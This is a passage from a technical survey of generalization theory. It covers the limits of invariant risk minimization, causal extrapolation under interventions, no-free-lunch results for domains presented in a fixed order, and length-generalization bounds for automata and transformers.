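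*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when IRM works. In its model, the label is 1 or −1. Some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while the others, called environmental features, have a mean and variance that depend on the domain. The observed input is a function of all these features. If that function is linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than environmental features. With the same number of domains or fewer, it relies on environmental features.

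An example with two domains and two environmental features shows why. Suppose that for cases with label 1 the features average (3, 1) in one domain and (1, 3) in the other, with the opposite signs for label −1 and the same variance throughout. For label 1, the sum of the features averages 4 in both domains, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both, and the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. That classifier is wrong about most cases in a new domain where the averages are (−3, −1). With a third training domain where the averages are (1, 1), the sum would violate the constraint, because it averages 2 there. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, in which case IRM would need thousands of training domains.

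If the observed input is a nonlinear function of the features, adding training domains may not help unless they roughly cover all the possible domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to the minimum of IRM's penalized objective and behave like the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, yet make the same predictions as ERM on nearly all cases from a test domain whose environmental features are far enough from those in training. If the relation between those features and the label is reversed in the test domain, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. IRM's penalty cannot prevent this because it measures invariance only where there are training data.

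Data from the training domains can therefore refute the claim that a set of features is invariant, but cannot confirm it. To extrapolate to a new domain, IRM assumes that whatever looks invariant in training will stay invariant. The theorem shows that in the nonlinear case this assumption can fail even when the true mechanism never changes.

### Knowing the mechanism is not enough

Christiansen and colleagues consider a more favourable case, in which the learner may already know the causal function on the training support. In their model, the outcome is f(X) plus noise, and a hidden variable may influence both X and the noise. For example, doctors may give higher doses to patients with more severe illness without recording the severity. New domains arise from interventions, which change how X is generated.

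If at least one possible intervention makes X independent of the hidden variable, as a randomized trial would, then f has the lowest worst-case risk of all predictors. If the expected interventions are milder, a predictor that also uses the dose as a clue to severity can do better than f, but it can do worse if the actual interventions go beyond the expected set.

Knowing f on the training support still does not determine it at higher doses, so the learner also needs a restriction on the function. Even a plausible restriction can leave a wide margin. Suppose the slope of f is never steeper than K, the new inputs lie at most a distance δ from the training support, and every intervention breaks the link to the hidden variable. If a predictor equals f on the support and respects the slope limit, its worst-case risk is within 4δ²K² of the best possible. With K = 2, this margin is 4 at δ = 0.5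 and 144 at δ = 3. Christiansen and colleagues also propose a method that assumes f continues as a straight line beyond the training range, which removes the margin if the assumption is true.

In their last impossibility result, a variable A describes the domain and affects the outcome only through X, and the learner knows that f is linear. If A can take values outside its training range and its effect on X could be any continuous function, the learner cannot determine which predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. The causal function remains safe, but any other predictor may do arbitrarily badly, because a new value of A could produce any dose. A similar problem arises when A is the identity of a hospital, since a new hospital is always a new value and may bring inputs that no earlier one had. To do better, the learner must make assumptions about how domains determine inputs as well as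 how inputs determine outcomes.

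## Domains in a fixed order

The methods in the last section make assumptions about how inputs or outcomes arise. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study how far a learner can extrapolate given only a list of possible rules and an order in which the inputs appear, without any probability distributions.

Their setting has infinitely many possible inputs, such as all strings of letters, and an unknown target rule that labels each input 0 or 1. The learner knows a hypothesis class, which is a set of rules that includes the target. A domain hierarchy is a sequence of finite regions

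X₁ ⊂ X₂ ⊂ X₃ ⊂ …

that grows until it has covered every input. At level n the learner sees the correct label of every input in Xₙ and outputs a rule for all inputs. The domain complexity of a target is the first level from which the learner's output is exactly the target and stays so.

A domain here is the set of inputs that a new level adds. Suppose the inputs are statements like "27 + 35 = 62", labeled true or false, and Xₙ contains all such statements about numbers with up to n digits. A model that is right on every statement in X₅ but wrong on some with six-digit numbers has fitted X₅ perfectly without identifying the target.

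### When a finite level is enough

If the required level may depend on the target, some learner succeeds exactly when the class is countable, meaning that its rules fit in a single list h₁, h₂, h₃, … . For a countable class, one such learner outputs the first rule on the list that fits all the labels so far. If the target is h₁₀₀, each of the 99 earlier rules differs from it on some input, and every input appears eventually. Once those inputs have appeared, the learner outputs h₁₀₀ from then on. Conversely, a successful learner outputs each target in response to some finite set of labelled inputs. There are only countably many such sets, so the class must be countable.

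This is a mild condition, since the class of all computer programs is countable. But the learner may never be able to confirm that it has succeeded. For example, the class might consist of "always 0" and, for each input, the rule that labels only that input 1. If "always 0" is the target and comes first on the list, the learner is correct from the start, but infinitely many other rules still fit the data at every level.

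If one level has to work for every target, the class must be finite. Any two rules must differ somewhere in the region seen up to that level, because otherwise the learner would get the same data for both and could output only one of them. A region of 20 inputs has 2²⁰ possible labellings, so it can separate at most about a million rules.

### Three rules are enough to fail

The required level in both results can depend on the order of the inputs. The guarantee in classical learning theory is stronger because one sample size works for every distribution. The counterpart here would be one level that works for every order, but Yang and colleagues prove that no class with more than two rules has such a level when the set of inputs is infinite.

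Suppose level N worked for every order, and take any three rules in the class. There are only two labels, so at every input at least two of the three rules agree. Since there are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, some pair f and g agree on infinitely many inputs. Some order begins with N of those inputs. At level N of that order, the learner has the same data whether the target is f or g, as in Zhao's two worlds, so it is wrong in at least one case. Letting the level depend on the target does not help, because N can be the larger of the levels for f and g.

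For example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers and the possible rules are "always 0", "always 1" and "1 for even numbers, 0 for odd numbers". The first and third rules agree on all odd numbers, so an order that starts with a million odd numbers can leave the learner unable to choose between them after a million labels. If only the first two rules were possible, a single label would identify the correct one.

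Yang and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem for domain generalization. The classical theorems concern learners that must allow for every possible labelling, and the usual remedy is a smaller class. Here the guarantee can fail even when the class has just three members, all known to the learner, because it depends on how the class relates to the order of the inputs.

The proof depends on having few labels. With k labels it needs k + 1 rules, and with numerical outcomes it can fail. A learner that knows the target is a straight line needs only two inputs, in any order, as an equivalent example from Yang and colleagues shows. In regression, restricting the function can therefore give a guarantee that holds for every order, which is impossible in classification.

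For an infinite class, how fast the required level grows with the complexity of the target also depends on the order. For any growth rate, some order makes the required level grow faster. Another order separates the first m rules on the list by level m, but constructing it requires knowing inputs on which the rules differ. Someone who can choose which data to collect next therefore has a reason to collect it where the candidate rules disagree.

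### Short strings and long ones

Length generalization, which means training on short inputs and predicting correctly on longer ones, is the best-studied case of a fixed order. Level N consists of all strings of up to N symbols. For targets up to a given complexity, the required training length is the smallest N for which any two different rules within that complexity limit disagree on some string in level N. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove that this length is enough for a learner that always outputs the simplest rule that fits the data, and that no learner can succeed with a shorter one.

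They apply this first to finite automata. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. If the target has q states, all strings of length up to 2q − 2 are enough.

The proof splits each string into a beginning and an ending. Beginnings of up to q symbols reach every state and cover every transition. To check whether two beginnings lead to the same state, the learner adds the same ending to both and compares the labels. Comparing labels with no ending added separates accepting states from rejecting ones. Allowing one more symbol in the ending then splits at least one group of states each time until all q are separate, because if one more symbol splits nothing, longer endings won't either. Endings of up to q − 2 symbols are therefore enough, and the two lengths add up to 2q − 2.

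An automaton that checks for at least nine a's needs ten states. If the target is known to have at most ten states, labeled strings of up to 18 symbols are enough to identify it. Strings of up to eight symbols are not enough, because they all have the label 0 and "always 0" fits them too. Without the limit on states, a much larger automaton could fit the strings of up to 18 symbols and still behave differently on longer ones.

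Transformers, the networks behind large language models, require a different description. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP the standard formalism for studying their abilities. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far in a string and compare the counts. Earlier guarantees for it were asymptotic, so they gave no training length. Chen and colleagues obtained explicit lengths for restricted programs with one or two layers of counting, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, settled the general case:

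| Rules | Measure of complexity | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | q states | 2q − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | size of the grammar | no computable bound |
| Restricted one-layer C-RASP | largest constant T | order T² |
| Restricted two-layer C-RASP | T, and K conditions in the first layer | T^O(K) |
| All two-layer C-RASP | size of the program | no computable bound |
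| C-RASP that counts only up to thresholds | size of the program | exponential |

A restricted one-layer program checks, roughly, whether the share of 1s in a string exceeds some fraction. Two of these fractions can differ by as little as about 1/T², so a string may need to be around T² symbols long before the required numbers of 1s differ by one.

Where the table lists no computable bound, a sufficient length still exists for every program size, because only finitely many programs have that size. But no algorithm can compute an upper limit on this length for all sizes. Such an algorithm would make it possible to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, by comparing them on all strings up to the limit. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the same for C-RASP. They write programs that accept a string only if its symbol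 counts solve a given polynomial equation in whole numbers. Deciding whether such an equation has a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve. The earlier two-layer bound still holds, because the restricted programs cannot express conditions with a constant, such as "at most four more a's than b's".

### What the bounds mean for transformers

The last row of the table is the most relevant to real systems, because computers store numbers with fixed precision. A transformer that also rounds inside its attention mechanism can count only up to a threshold. The exponential bound for such transformers is tight in the worst case, since a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can check whether a string contains at least 2^p a's. At p = 20 that is about a million a's, and no shorter string has the label 1.

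This applies to the hardest rules that a transformer of a given size can express, and many useful rules are much easier. In experiments, transformers often generalize part of the way, for instance from length 50 to 150 or from 40 to 500, and then get worse. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that training would need impractically long strings to do better. That may be one cause, but the theorems assume an ideal learner, so they can't distinguish it from a training method that fails to find a rule even when the data determine it. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30 digits did generalize to 60, so example length mattered more than model size.

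The number of training strings is a separate problem. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, too many to train on. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for threshold-counting and one-layer C-RASP, it is enough to train on the strings with a short compressed description, such as "*a* repeated a million times". This reduces the sufficient number of strings from doubly exponential in the size of the program to singly exponential.

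They use the result to explain why transformers fail to generalize on the rule "an even number of a's, and at most k of them", even at k = 50. C-RASP can express this rule, which should make it learnable. The new bound is exponential in k for this rule but polynomial for the plain threshold "more than k a's", and in their experiments transformers did much better on thresholds. The explanation is plausible, but both bounds are upper bounds, so the harder rule may not need that many strings.

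Results about length also do not carry over to other orders. A lab might hope that a model trained on easy theorems will prove hard ones, or that one trained on short plans will make long ones. The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule this out, since it establishes only that some orders are bad, and its proof constructs the bad ones for that purpose. But a bound for string length is not evidence about the order from easy to hard.

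### Few mistakes without identification

The learner's task becomes much easier if it only has to avoid repeated mistakes. In the online version, it predicts the labels of each new region before seeing them, and Yang and colleagues count one mistake for every level on which any prediction is wrong. The smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee for every target and every order is the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is at most 19 for a class of a million rules. By contrast, even with three rules, no single level is enough to guarantee identification of the target under every order.

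The difference is clearest for singleton indicators, which are rules that assign the label 1 to exactly one input. A learner that predicts 0 until it has seen a 1 makes at most one mistake, whatever the order of the inputs. But after N inputs labeled 0, every rule whose 1-labeled input has not yet appeared still fits the data, so no fixed amount of data is enough to identify every target, even if the learner knows the order in advance.

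The gap also exists when "always 0" is wrong on many inputs, where more is at stake. Suppose the inputs are patients, each record names the hospital, and the target assigns 1 to every patient at one unknown hospital and 0 to all others. A learner that predicts 0 until a 1 appears still makes mistakes on at most one level. But until then, its rule is wrong for every patient at that hospital, and if a level adds 10,000 of them at once, the 10,000 wrong predictions count as one mistake.

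A bound on mistakes is therefore a weaker guarantee than correct extrapolation now. It limits how many mistakes the learner can make, but, as with low cumulative regret in the repeated game, the learner may still be wrong on the next domain.

### If some error is acceptable

Hardly anyone needs a predictor that is right on every possible input, so a more modest goal than exact identification is low error under some fixed test distribution. When the order is known, the learner can reach this goal without extrapolating. A rule that fits all the labels so far can be wrong only on unseen inputs, so its error is at most their total probability, which falls to zero as the levels grow. This bound becomes small only when the learner has already seen nearly everything that the test is likely to contain.

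*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves a limit on how much error can grow with string length for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings (signals that mark each symbol's position). If the trained model disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of random strings up to a sufficient length K, it disagrees on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length.

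The reason is that such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Henry and colleagues combine the model and the target into one automaton of this kind, which records whether the two have ever disagreed. This combined automaton can change state at most C times. Most random strings that are long enough bring it to a state it cannot leave, so further symbols cannot cause a new disagreement. With a two-letter alphabet, C = 20 and ε = 1%, a training length of 78 is enough.

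Using longer training strings can also reduce the number needed. In the same example, the guarantee at length 20 allows for as few as one string in about a million having reached a final state. At length 40, at least half have, so the number of strings it requires falls by a factor of at least 500,000. When Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and tested them on strings five times longer, lengthening the training strings also greatly reduced the number needed.

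This answers much of the objection, but only for one order and for random strings, which are not much like real text. The bound on C also depends on how many different numbers the computer can represent, so for a full-precision model it is far too large to give a realistic training length.

When the order is unknown, the problem remains even if we tolerate some error. The rules f and g from the three-rule argument agree on infinitely many inputs, and in an unlucky order those inputs come first. Let Δ be the test probability of the inputs on which f and g differ. Any prediction on such an input is wrong under f or under g, so the two error rates add up to at least Δ, and at least one of them is Δ/2 or more, however many of the shared inputs the learner has seen.

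The out-of-support theorem of Yang and colleagues extends this argument to random sampling. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution Q, and the test distribution gives every input some probability. If Q also gives every input some probability and the class is finite, enough examples will identify the target with high probability. With ten rules, each pair of which differs on at least 1% of the training distribution, about 680 examples give a 95% chance of identifying the target. But for any class with at least three rules, there is also a Q, with infinitely many inputs in its support, under which every learner fails for some target. However large the sample, the error stays above a fixed level with probability at least one half. The proof puts all of Q's probability on inputs where f and g agree.

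Unlike the support limit of mixtures, this theorem applies to every learner, even one that knows the target is one of three rules. In the example with whole numbers, suppose Q produces only odd numbers and half of the test cases are even. If every training label is 0, both "always 0" and "1 for even numbers" fit, and whatever the learner outputs has an error of at least 25% under one of them. The learner needs one even number in its training data to tell which of the two is right, no matter how many odd numbers it has seen.
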